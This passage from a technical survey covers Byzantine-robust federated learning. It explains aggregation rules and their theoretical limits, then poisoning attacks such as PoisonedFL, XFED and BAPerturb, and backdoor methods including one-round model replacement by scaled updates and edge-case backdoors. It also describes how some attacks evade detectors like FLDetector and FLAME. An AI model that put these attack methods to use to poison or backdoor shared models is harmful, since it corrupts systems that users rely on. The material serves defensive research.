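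The number of parameters $d$ does not appear in the table, yet *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) finds that the coordinate-wise rules can be worse than the best possible by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, which is 1,000 for a million parameters. The two results are compatible because they compare the error with different quantities. Allouah and colleagues use the variation of the honest updates summed over all parameters, while the other paper uses the variation in the single direction where it is largest. The sum can be $d$ times as large.

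### What a convergence guarantee promises

Aggregation rules act on one round, but training takes hundreds or thousands of them. A convergence theorem connects the two. The one by Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, bounds the gradient of $\mathcal{L}$, the average loss of the honest clients, over $T$ rounds:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}(w_{t-1})\rVert^2 \leq O\left(c\,p\,\zeta^2 + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{LF_0}{T}\left(c\,p+\frac{1}{n}\right)} + \frac{LF_0}{T}\right)$$

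$p$ is the fraction of clients that are malicious, $\zeta^2$ measures how much the honest clients' gradients differ from one another, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise within one client's gradients. The constant $c$ depends on the aggregation rule, $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change, and $F_0$ is how far the initial loss is above its minimum. The last two terms shrink as training continues, but the first does not.

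The theorem guarantees that training will nearly reach a point where small changes to the model no longer reduce the honest clients' average loss. This holds whatever the malicious clients send, even if they collude and know every honest update. The guarantee requires honest clients to send their momentum, a running average of their recent gradients. Otherwise an attacker could hide a small bias in the noise of every round and let it accumulate.

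But a point where the loss stops improving is not necessarily a good model, since neural networks have many such points. A low average loss can also hide a high loss for one group of users, or a backdoor that changes only a few outputs. Karimireddy and colleagues say they are concerned with overall accuracy, not with any "subproblem". The theorem's $O$ notation omits constants, so it does not give an accuracy figure. The theorem also assumes limits on heterogeneity and on the fraction of participants who are malicious, and the server cannot verify either one.

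### The error that heterogeneity leaves behind

The term $c\,p\,\zeta^2$ would remain under any aggregation rule, for the following reasons.

1. The server knows an upper limit on the number of malicious clients but not who they are.
2. Honest clients hold different data, so a few of them may send updates unlike all the rest.
3. A malicious client can send exactly what an honest client with some other dataset would have sent.
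4. The same set of updates can therefore come from two different situations. In one, the unusual clients are malicious and the server should ignore them. In the other, they are honest and the server should include them.
5. A rule that receives the same updates produces the same output, but the correct outputs differ, so the rule must be wrong in at least one of the situations.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, use two situations that the server cannot tell apart in their proof. In a small version, ten clients train a model with one parameter, and at most two are malicious. Eight clients always send updates that pull the parameter toward 0, and the other two send updates that pull it toward 1, each in proportion to the distance. If those two are malicious, the right answer is 0. If they are honest and two of the eight are malicious, six honest clients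 pull toward 0 and two toward 1, so the right answer is 0.25. The server's best compromise is 0.125, which is off by 0.125 in either case. More rounds do not help because the two situations produce identical updates in every round.

To state the general result, the same work describes heterogeneity with two numbers, $G$ and $B$. For the set $H$ of honest clients and every possible model,

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H}\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_i - \nabla\mathcal{L}\rVert^2 \leq G^2 + B^2\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}\rVert^2$$

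$G$ covers the disagreement that remains when training has finished, and $B$ covers the extra disagreement while the model is still far from a solution. The squared gradient that remains is then at least

$$\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2$$

In the ten-client case $G^2$ is 0.1875 and $B$ is 0, and the formula gives 0.0156, which is 0.125 squared.

The result also lowers the breakdown point from one half to $1/(2+B^2)$, which is a third when $B = 1$ and a quarter when $B^2 = 2$. Heterogeneity can therefore make training impossible at shares of malicious clients that the rules nominally tolerate. Allouah and colleagues tested this by giving each of ten honest clients images of a single handwritten digit and adding between one and nine malicious clients that reversed the sign of their gradients. Median, trimmed mean, geometric median and Krum all failed once more than a quarter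 of the clients were malicious, even when combined with the mixing step described below.

The error floor disappears if a model is flexible enough to fit every honest client's data at once, because all honest gradients are then zero at the solution, which makes $G$ zero. Karimireddy and colleagues proved convergence in this case, provided that the malicious fraction is small compared with $1/B^2$, and they consider such flexibility typical of large neural networks. Their result does not apply to the keyboard users in Ohio and Texas, because no shared model can fit both groups unless it receives information about the user's location.

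### Mixing updates before aggregation

Much of the damage from heterogeneity is avoidable, however. Suppose about half of the honest clients send +1 and the rest −1. The mean is about 0, but the median, Krum and the geometric median all return +1 or −1. Karimireddy and colleagues saw this effect when they trained a model with 20 honest clients, no attackers and some digits much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for Krum, 82.6% for the geometric median and 80.4% for the coordinate-wise median. Models trained with these three robust rules had largely learned the two or three most common digits, while centred clipping matched the accuracy of plain averaging.

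Their remedy, bucketing, puts the updates into random groups of $s$, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages. The averages differ less from one another than the original updates did, because their variance falls by a factor of $s$. With groups of two, Krum rose to 93.3%, the geometric median to 97.3% and the coordinate-wise median to 95.6%. But one malicious client contaminates its whole group. If five of 25 clients are malicious, groups of two give 13 averages, of which up to five are contaminated. Groups of three give only nine averages, so contaminated ones can form a majority.

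Nearest-neighbour mixing, from *Fixing by Mixing*, avoids the random grouping. The server replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, itself included:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j=1}^{n-f}\Delta_{i:j}$$

where $\Delta_{i:j}$ is the $j$-th closest update to $\Delta_i$. In the example of ten clients, the nine closest updates to any honest one are the nine honest ones, so all nine become exactly 1.0. The −9 becomes −0.13. The median and the trimmed mean of the mixed values are then both 1.0, the honest mean.

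Allouah and colleagues compared the two methods on handwritten digits with 17 clients, four of them malicious, and very uneven data. The table gives each combination's lowest accuracy across five attacks. Without malicious clients, averaging reached 98.0%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
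| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Mixing clearly helps here, but the theory does not explain why it helps this much. The theorem in *Fixing by Mixing* bounds the coefficient after mixing by $\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1)$, which can be smaller than the original coefficient $\kappa$ only if fewer than one client in nine is malicious. In the experiment, almost one client in four was malicious.

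### The chance of a malicious majority

So far the malicious share of the updates has been fixed, but in a cross-device federation it depends on whom the server samples. If the server draws $n$ clients at random from a large population with malicious fraction $p$, the chance of at least one malicious client in the round is $1-(1-p)^n$, and the chance of a malicious majority is

$$\sum_{k > n/2}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

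If one phone in a thousand is malicious, a cohort of 6,500 phones, the size Google used for its Japanese keyboard model, will include at least one malicious phone in 99.8% of rounds. If one in ten thousand is malicious, this will happen in 48% of rounds. A malicious majority is practically impossible in both cases, but it can occur in small cohorts, as the figures for a malicious fraction of 20% show.

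| Clients per round | At least one malicious | Malicious majority | Malicious majority at least once in 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 91.4% | 1.2% | 99.7% |
| 21 | 99.1% | 0.10% | 38% |
| 31 | 99.9% | 0.009% | 4.3% |
| 51 | Over 99.99% | 0.00008% | 0.04% |

In these formulas, $p$ must be the malicious share of available clients, which can be well above the attacker's share of all clients. Rules with a low breakdown point also fail long before the attacker has a majority. With 51 clients in a round, Bulyan tolerates 12 malicious ones, but if 20% of available clients are malicious, about a fifth of rounds contain more than 12.

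Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, derived a cohort size that is large enough to avoid this problem. To keep the chance of a malicious majority in any of $T$ rounds below $q$, it suffices to sample

$$n \geq \left\lceil \frac{\ln(4T/q)}{D(\tfrac12, p)} \right\rceil + 2, \qquad D(\tfrac12, p) = \tfrac12\ln\frac{1}{4p(1-p)}$$

For 500 rounds and $q = 1\%$, the formula gives 10 clients when 1% are malicious, 26 when 10% are and 57 when 20% are, regardless of the federation's size. The formula is conservative, since the table shows that 51 clients are more than enough when 20% are malicious. In an experiment with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious, training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients per round.

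Larger cohorts cost more communication. Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, keep the cohort small and have the server remember the clients it did not sample. The server stores the latest momentum of every client and applies the robust rule to all of them in every round. If each client takes part with probability $q$, its stored momentum changes as follows:

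$$m_i^t = \begin{cases}(1-\alpha q)\,m_i^{t-1} + \alpha\, g_i^t & \text{if client } i \text{ takes part}\\ (1-\alpha q)\,m_i^{t-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $g_i^t$ is the new gradient and $\alpha$ sets how much it counts. Old contributions fade at the same rate whether or not the client takes part, which keeps the random sampling from adding extra noise. The malicious share of what the server aggregates always equals their share of all clients, even if they dominate the current sample.

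The experiments used 25 clients, five of them malicious. With 10% participation, the server receives updates from two or three clients in a typical round, and the malicious ones outnumber the honest ones in about 7% of rounds. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, methods that applied a robust rule only to the sampled clients collapsed within the first pass through the data. Delayed momentum trained stably and had the highest final accuracy in most settings, though it did poorly with some aggregation rules.

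The proof covers a much smaller fraction of malicious clients than the experiments. For an aggregation rule with $c = 10$, Otsuka and colleagues calculate that this fraction must stay below $1/(600(1-q))$, or about 0.2% when the participation rate $q$ is 10%, whereas they tested 20%. They have not yet tested attacks designed to exploit the stored momentum. The method suits organisations better than phones because the server must recognise each client and store a list of numbers as long as the model for each one, and the theorem assumes that all clients take part in the first round. The phones in Google's keyboard training joined only about two rounds each on average.

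### Learning how much each client should count

Most robust rules weight the clients they keep equally. After the server has excluded some clients, the remaining ones may hold too few examples of some categories, and equal weights do nothing to correct this. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, presented at the conference ICLR in 2026, train the weights together with the model:

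$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i f_i(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model, $f_i$ is the loss of client $i$ and $w_i$ is the client's weight. The weights add up to one, none may exceed a cap, and only a fixed number may be nonzero, so the server always excludes some clients. Each training step takes two exchanges. First, the clients send gradients, and the server combines them using the old weights to build a trial model. The clients then report their loss and gradient on the trial model. A client gains weight if its reported loss is low and if its first gradient points the same way as the weighted gradient on the trial model.

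The method, called FedLAW, is meant for organisations that take part in every round. Its theory assumes that no malicious update is larger in norm than the largest honest one, a condition the server can approximate by clipping updates. In tests with 200 clients, of which 10% to 40% were malicious, it usually did better than the established rules. On CIFAR-10, with moderately uneven data and 40% of clients training on false labels, it reached 70.5% accuracy, against 62.2% for Bulyan, the next best. When the data were very uneven and the malicious clients reversed their gradients, its lead narrowed, with 59.4% against 56.2%. Bulyan could come second in the false-label test, even though 40% is far above its breakdown point, because a breakdown point is the limit under the worst possible attack and a rule can survive weaker attacks beyond it.

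The weights favour clients with low losses, so an honest client whose data the model fits badly may lose influence along with the malicious ones. The cap on individual weights limits this effect but does not remove it. A malicious client can also report a false loss to make itself look useful. Parsa and colleagues give a separate proof for attackers who falsify both the loss and the gradient.

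## Poisoning that stays within the spread of honest updates

Robust rules limit the damage from extreme values, but an attacker does not have to send any. Honest updates vary, so a malicious client can send a value that an honest client might well have sent.

Suppose a parameter has already reached its best value. The honest updates then average zero, though noise and differences in data make them vary. Seven honest clients send −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and three malicious clients all send 0.2. The malicious updates aren't outliers, since one honest client also sent 0.2 and another sent 0.3. But every rule now moves the parameter away from its best value.

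| Rule | Result (honest mean: 0) |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.06 |
| Trimmed mean, removing three values at each end | 0.125 |
| Median | 0.15 |
| Krum | 0.2 |

The mean moves least because it averages the three malicious values with seven honest ones. Krum does worst because it selects updates with close neighbours, and the three malicious updates are identical. Trimming would fail even if it removed every malicious value. If the attackers sent 0.4, the server would discard their three updates along with the three lowest honest ones, and the remaining four average 0.15.

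Poisoning within the spread of honest updates is consistent with the guarantees of robust rules, which allow an error proportional to that spread. When 20% of clients are malicious, the robustness coefficient $\kappa$ is at least one third, so no rule can guarantee an error below $\sqrt{1/3}$, or about 58%, of the honest standard deviation in a single round.

A single shift of 0.15 does little harm, but attackers can repeat it. Suppose their updates are 0.2 above the honest mean in every round, while honest clients pull the parameter back by 1% of its distance from the best value. Under the median, the parameter is 9.5 away from its best value after 100 rounds. It eventually settles 15 away, where the honest pull cancels the shift, and this distance is 50 times the largest honest update in the example. If the attackers pushed up in one round and down in the next, the parameter would never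 be more than 0.15 away. Honest noise changes sign in much the same way, which is why it does not ruin the model.

### Why many parameters make it worse

Suppose that honest updates vary independently in each of $d$ parameters, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The typical distances are then:

- $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from an honest update to the honest mean
- $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma\sqrt{d}$ between two honest updates
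- $z\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from the honest mean to a malicious update that is off by $z\sigma$ in every parameter
- $\sqrt{1+z^2}\,\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from that malicious update to an honest one

If $z$ is below 1, the malicious update is closer to the mean than a typical honest update, and closer to each honest update than they are to one another. A rule that measures distance will therefore rank it above honest updates. With a million parameters, the malicious update is still 1,000 times as far from the mean as its shift in any single parameter. Honest updates are at least as far from the mean, but in different directions, so averaging 50 of them reduces the error by a factor of about seven, while malicious shifts that all point the same way are not reduced by averaging.

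Checking each parameter separately does not help either, because each shift looks normal on its own. Small errors in $d$ parameters combine into a total error $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as each one, so the coordinate-wise rules can fall far short of the best possible rule. Real updates are not independent across parameters, so these distances are only a rough guide.

### Early attacks

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that stops a model from learning while staying within the spread of honest updates. The attackers shift every parameter away from the honest mean by a small multiple of its standard deviation, chosen so that a few honest clients will probably have moved further from the mean in the same direction. If 24 of 50 clients are malicious, two such honest clients are enough to make the malicious value the median. The attackers do not need to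 know the aggregation rule or see anyone else's data, because they estimate the honest mean and spread from the clients they control. This works in the paper's experiments because all clients have data from the same distribution.

On CIFAR-10, the model reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. With 20% of 51 clients malicious, it lost 28% of that accuracy under plain averaging, 45% under a trimmed mean, 52% under Bulyan and 66% under Krum. Bulyan does badly because its first step discards many honest updates, so malicious ones can make up nearly half of those that remain. Plain averaging lost the least accuracy, as in the example above, but it has no protection against huge updates.

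Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, instead tried to reverse the model's learning. In each round their attacker solves

$$\max\ s^{\top}(w - w')$$

where $w$ is the global model that the server would have produced without the attack and $w'$ is the one it produces with it. The vector $s$ contains +1 for each parameter that would have risen and −1 for each that would have fallen. In the main version the attacker knows the aggregation rule. With full knowledge it also sees every honest client's model, while with partial knowledge it sees only what its own clients would have sent. The table shows error rates on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) with 20 of 100 clients malicious and moderately uneven data.

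| Rule | No attack | Random values from the honest spread | False labels | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 10% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Median | 6% | 6% | 16% | 28% | 32% |

Random values drawn from the honest spread did no harm, so the damage comes from the direction of the malicious updates. False labels, a form of data poisoning, did much less damage than crafted updates. Fang and colleagues also attacked logistic regression, a simpler model covered by the aggregation rules' theoretical guarantees, and raised its error under the trimmed mean from 12% to 52%. The guarantees still held because they leave out constant factors.

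Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, turned the search for the largest unremarkable shift into a general method. The attacker starts from the average honest update and moves away from it in a fixed direction for as long as the result still looks ordinary. In the version called Min-Max, "ordinary" means that the malicious update $\Delta_m$ is no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

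$$\max_i \lVert \Delta_m - \Delta_i \rVert \leq \max_{i,j} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert$$

Min-Sum places a similar limit on the sum of squared distances. For both versions, the attacker needs honest updates to measure against but does not need to know the aggregation rule. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr reported accuracy losses 1.5 to 60 times as large as those from earlier attacks.

### Keeping one direction across rounds

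Fang's attack recomputes its direction in every round. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* tested the effect of this by running the attack against trimmed-mean aggregation on MNIST. For nearly the first 1,000 rounds, about 10% of the entries in the malicious updates changed sign from one round to the next, and the global model's error was high. In the last 1,500 rounds or so, over 40% changed sign. Much of each malicious update then cancelled the previous one, and the model recovered.

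The researchers' own attack, PoisonedFL, picks a random direction at the start and keeps to it. If $g^t$ is the aggregated update in round $t$ and $s$ is a random list of plus and minus signs, the objective is

$$\max \left\lVert \sum_{t=1}^{T} g^t \right\rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} g^t\right) = s$$

The direction can be random because a model that moves far enough in almost any direction stops working. The attacker checks successive global models to see whether the malicious updates are having an effect, and sends smaller ones if they are not. The attacker therefore needs no access to honest updates or to the aggregation rule, which removes the strongest assumption of Fang's attack and of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's. However, PoisonedFL assumes that the attacker can register many fake clients and coordinate them throughout training.

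The experiments used 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, or one fake client in six, and the server sampled 10% of clients per round. On MNIST, the error rate rose from 2% to 89% under the trimmed mean and from 5% to 86% under the median. On CIFAR-10, it rose from about 35% to 90% under both, no better than guessing among ten categories. The weakest result was on a dataset of customer purchases, where the error rate under a filtering defence called FLAME rose only from 12% to 28%.

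On the same purchase data, when the server clipped long updates, PoisonedFL moved the global model more than ten times as far from its starting point as any of the seven older attacks. Clipping limits the length of each update, but PoisonedFL's updates all pushed the model in the same direction, so the shifts accumulated.

FLDetector assumes that an honest client's updates follow a consistent pattern from round to round and that a malicious client's do not. PoisonedFL's fake clients send such consistent updates that FLDetector classified all of them as honest. The researchers then designed two detectors specifically for PoisonedFL, one that looks for updates whose signs never change and one that looks for updates that are too similar to each other. Both worked until the attackers added some random variation to the updates, which hid the fake clients while still doing most of the damage.

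### Attacking without coordination

Controlling and synchronising a fifth of a million phones would take a large network of compromised devices. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) removes the need for coordination. In its scenario, malware infects many phones, and each copy works alone, using only its phone's data and the global models it receives. Each copy computes an honest update and shifts it in the direction opposite to the update itself. It limits the size of the shift based on how far the global model has typically moved between rounds.

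The attack probably works without communication because honest clients with similar data have similar updates, so reversing each one separately pushes the model in roughly the same direction. The shared global model and identical malware coordinate the phones without messages between them, but the attacker still has to infect enough devices.

In the main tests, 20% of clients were malicious. On MNIST, XFED lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points under the median, 15 under the trimmed mean and 13 under Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates that Krum rates best. Accuracy fell by 79 points under FLAME, which groups updates by direction and excludes suspicious groups. On CIFAR-10, the losses were 26 points under the median, 51 under the trimmed mean, 22 under Multi-Krum and 68 under FLAME. An update that passes a filtering defence counts in full, and Mouri and colleagues say the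 losses under such defences were large because they built XFED to avoid looking like an outlier.

FLTrust did much better, losing 7 points on MNIST and 9 on CIFAR-10. The server trains on its own small, clean dataset and gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction. It can therefore recognise a reversed update even if it is no larger than the honest ones. The server needs representative data for this, which many federations exist to avoid collecting. On the purchase data, the model's accuracy fell from 74% to 62% when Mouri and colleagues made the server's dataset less balanced.

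### Adapting to the defence's boundary

Defences usually treat an update inside some trusted region as good for the model. *Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI conference AAAI, challenges this assumption. It divides defences by how they treat the region's edge. Those with a hard boundary, such as Krum, either admit an update or exclude it, while those with softer boundaries gradually reduce its weight. The paper's attack, BAPerturb, chooses a starting point near the edge, using a different procedure for each kind of boundary, and then slightly alters the update's direction. These shifts again accumulate over many rounds.

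BAPerturb's procedure depends on the kind of boundary, so the attacker still needs to know something about the defence. The method also assumes that the attacker controls several clients together. It drops the assumption that one notion of "close to the honest updates" suits every defence.

Zhao and colleagues tested 13 aggregation methods in federations of 1,000 to 3,400 clients, with 10% taking part in each round. On MNIST, the error rate under attack was 88% for the geometric median, 72% for Bulyan and 14% for Multi-Krum. On CIFAR-10, most methods had an error rate of 90%, equivalent to random guessing, though Multi-Krum's was 46%. The attack barely affected two defences. FLAME had error rates of 2% on MNIST and 18% on CIFAR-10, and RoseAgg, which reduces the weight of suspicious updates, had 2% and 20%.

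### How far the defences really fail

No defence held up in every test, and the same defence often did well in one and badly in another. The table gives accuracy on MNIST, listing the pre-attack figure first where the researchers reported it.

| Defence | PoisonedFL | XFED | BAPerturb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 95% → 14% | 95% → 82% | 62% |
| Trimmed mean | 98% → 11% | 95% → 80% | 31% |
| Multi-Krum | 98% → 25% | 95% → 82% | 86% |
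| FLAME | 97% → 11% | 93% → 14% | 98% |
| FLTrust | 97% → 11% | 95% → 88% | Not tested |

Too many malicious clients cannot explain most of the defenses' failures. The median and the trimmed mean tolerate just under half of the clients being malicious, and the tests of PoisonedFL and XFED used a sixth and a fifth. Baruch and colleagues also ran an MNIST test with 12 malicious clients out of 51, the most that Bulyan tolerates. For BAPerturb, Zhao and colleagues specify only that fewer than half of the clients are malicious, so the number may or may not have been within Bulyan's limit when it performed poorly.

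The defences were not badly tuned either, at least in the settings that matter most. Fang and colleagues told the server how many clients were malicious, so the trimmed mean could remove the right number of values. The server in the PoisonedFL experiments also had this number, and its clipping limit was the average length of the genuine updates, which a real server would have to estimate.

But none of the tests of the three recent attacks included client momentum, bucketing or nearest-neighbour mixing, which are among the strongest defences. Momentum narrows the spread of honest updates that these attacks hide in, but it does not remove lasting differences between clients' data, so it would probably weaken the attacks without stopping them. The experiments show that several popular defences fail, but not how well the best available combination would work.

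An attack is easier to hide when clients' data differ, but it does not require such differences. Baruch and colleagues gave all clients similar data, as did Mouri and colleagues on five of their six datasets. In the PoisonedFL study, older attacks became weaker when clients had similar data, but PoisonedFL still reduced the CIFAR-10 model to guessing. Each genuine client in the study's MNIST experiment had only 50 images, and honest updates based on so few examples are noisy even if every client's data come from the same distribution.

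Results also vary greatly between laboratories. When Mouri and colleagues ran PoisonedFL on MNIST, accuracy fell by 14 points under the trimmed mean, 7 under FLTrust and 4 under FLAME, compared with more than 80 points for each in the original study. They attribute the smaller drops to the attack's sensitivity to its settings and its poor fit with small federations. Training length may also matter, since the original experiment ran for 6,000 rounds and theirs ran for 275, with 600 images per client instead of 50. An attack that relies on accumulation should do less damage in a short run with less noise. That cannot be the whole explanation, because when a federation of 10,000 clients trained for 500 rounds on the purchase data, PoisonedFL lowered accuracy by 62 points under the trimmed mean but by fewer than five under FLTrust and FLAME.

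Since different defences fail against different attacks, a server could switch between defences. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) found that choosing adaptively among existing defences kept a model robust even when a substantial share of the updates were poisoned. It also introduced an attack, Trapsetter, which lowered accuracy by a further 8–10% compared with earlier attacks.

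## Backdoors and other targeted changes to the model

A backdoor, unlike the attacks described so far, leaves the model working normally except on inputs the attacker has chosen. *Backdoor attacks and defense mechanisms in federated learning* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a road-sign classifier that reads signs correctly unless a small yellow square, called the trigger, appears in the corner of the image, in which case it reports a speed limit.

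Some backdoors respond to features that occur naturally in the input, so the attacker doesn't need to add a mark, and ordinary users can trigger them without knowing it. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) call these semantic backdoors in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*. They trained an image classifier to label green cars as birds and a word predictor to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

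Ordinary accuracy tests miss backdoors because they contain few or none of the chosen inputs. If a share $q$ of the test inputs activates the backdoor, measured accuracy can fall by at most $q$. CIFAR-10 has 30 green cars among its 50,000 training images, or 0.06%. If the test images have the same share, a model that gets every green car wrong loses at most 0.06 percentage points of accuracy. If a yellow square activates the backdoor, a test set without yellow squares would show no loss.

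A tester who knew the trigger could find the backdoor immediately, but the number of possible triggers is enormous. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) proved in *Attack of the Tails* that checking whether a common type of neural network gives the right answer on every possible input is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in all cases. This is a worst-case result, so a tester may still find cruder backdoors in practice.

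### Installing a whole model in one round

A single client can set the average to any value if it knows the sum of the honest updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used this to replace the global model with a backdoored one. They also showed that the attacker does not need to know the sum near the end of training.

The attacker first trains a model $X$ that does both the normal task and the backdoor task. To install it, the attacker needs the average update to equal $X - w_t$. With $n$ equally weighted clients, the earlier formula for forcing an average gives

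$$\Delta_n = n(X - w_t) - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\Delta_i$$

When the global model has nearly converged, it already fits the honest clients' data about as well as one model can. Each honest client still pulls it toward its own data, but these pulls go in different directions and almost cancel. The last sum is then close to zero, which leaves

$$\Delta_n \approx n(X - w_t)$$

When the server averages updates from 100 clients, the attacker multiplies its change by 100 to offset the averaging. Suppose a parameter is 2.00 in the global model and 2.03 in the attacker's model, and the 99 honest updates average 0.001. The attacker sends 3.00, and the new value is 2.00 + (3.00 + 0.099)/100, or about 2.031. Without the multiplication, the attacker would send 0.03 and the new value would be about 2.001. When clients have unequal weights, the factor is one divided by the attacker's weight.

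Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and on Reddit posts with about 80,000 users as clients, both with a scaling factor of 100. One malicious client in one round raised backdoor accuracy, the share of backdoor inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output, to almost 100% without changing accuracy on the main task. Poisoned data without the scaling did not introduce the backdoor in one round. With repeated attacks on CIFAR-10, an attacker with 1% of the clients did as well as a data poisoner with 20%. The researchers also planted ten word-prediction backdoors at once, each with at least 90% accuracy, and main-task accuracy fell by less than 1%.

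The image results are narrower than they look, because the 1,000 test images for each backdoor were rotated and cropped versions of only three photographs, and no honest client had training images with the backdoor feature. Backdoors also disappeared quickly when they were planted early in training, when honest clients' updates share a direction and do not cancel each other out.

Some robust aggregation rules make the attack easier. Krum picks a single update instead of averaging, so the attacker no longer has to scale its update and can submit a backdoored model close to the current one. The coordinate-wise median blocks model replacement, but in the Reddit experiment it lowered the word predictor's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% with no attacker present.

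Researchers now regard one-round replacement as a strong attack that few real attackers could carry out. Wang and colleagues point out that the attacker needs a nearly converged model and must know quantities such as the number of clients almost exactly. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) considers one-round replacement less realistic than having malicious clients send smaller backdoored updates over many rounds.

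### What clipping and noise change

Replacement depends on an unusually long update, which the server can clip. If the limit is $\tau$, the attacker's update can move the average by at most $\tau/n$, so in one round the global model covers at most this share of the distance to $X$:

$$\frac{\tau}{n\,\lVert X - w_t\rVert}$$

Suppose the backdoored model $X$ is 0.5 away from the global model and the server averages updates from 100 clients. To replace the global model with $X$, the attacker must send an update of length 50. If the server limits updates to length 2, the attacker can move the model only 0.02 in one round, or 4% of the way to $X$. It could repeat this for 25 rounds, but honest clients may undo some of the change in between. To succeed in a single round, it must find a backdoored model within 0.02 of the current one.

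Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, argued on these grounds that the threat had been overstated. They trained a digit classifier on the handwriting of 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain writers' 7s as 1s, and honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of those 7s. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length (norm) below 2. With one malicious client in every round, limiting the norm of each update to 3 stopped the attack, even though the attacker knew the limit, and had almost no effect on the main task. A limit of 5 was too loose, but worked much better when the server also added a little random noise to the model. Even without a defence, the attack weakened once fewer than 1% of clients were malicious.

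The noise was far weaker than differential privacy would need to protect anyone's data. It still helps because a backdoor that fits within a clipping limit consists of small, precise changes, which noise can disrupt.

These results hold up for handwriting but less well for text. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the handwriting experiment and found that clipping and noise together cut backdoor accuracy to 16%. On Reddit text, two backdoors still had 57% and 55% accuracy under the same combination. In a similar test by Bagdasaryan and colleagues with 1,000 clients per round, backdoors remained effective when 5% of the clients were malicious. Settings strict enough to stop the backdoors also greatly reduced the word predictor's accuracy on ordinary text.

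Clipping helps more against backdoors that require a larger change to the model. To make "delicious" follow "pasta from Astoria is", the attacker needed an update of length 53.3. When the much rarer word "tastes" replaced "is", an update of length 26.7 was enough. Clipping to a length of 15 would leave 28% of the first update and 56% of the second.

### Backdoors on rare inputs

Wang and colleagues based their reply to Sun and colleagues on this difference. They used edge cases, their term for inputs that a model would normally classify correctly but that rarely occur in the training data. Formally, every input $x$ in the attacker's set has a probability $P(x) \leq p$ for some small $p > 0$. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, they used photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which the dataset does not contain, and labelled them as trucks. For a digit classifier, they used 7s from old Swedish church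 records. For a tweet classifier, they used tweets praising the film director Yorgos Lanthimos and labelled them as negative.

Such backdoors survive because honest clients have no data that would correct them. They can also be small. Wang and colleagues proved this by relating backdoors to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a finished model. If alterations of size $\varepsilon$ can fool a network on each of the attacker's inputs, then a change to the weights of one layer can make the network misclassify the same inputs unaltered, and this change need be no larger than

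$$\lVert W - W' \rVert \leq \varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{|D_{\text{edge}}|}}{\rho}$$

$W$ and $W'$ are the layer's weights before and after the backdoor is inserted, $|D_{\text{edge}}|$ is the number of backdoor inputs, and $\rho$ measures how distinct the examples are at that layer. A backdoor on few inputs can therefore fit within a tight clipping limit. However, the proof requires a layer with at least as many units as examples, so it does not directly apply to an ordinary network trained on a large dataset.

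In the experiments, an attacker took part in one round out of ten. Malicious updates that stayed within a chosen length got past clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum, the geometric median and weak noise on both the CIFAR-10 images and the tweets. Attackers who could alter only their training data got past clipping and the geometric median, but Krum and Multi-Krum mostly stopped them on the images. Across five tasks, the attacks worked when 0.5% to 1% of all clients were malicious.

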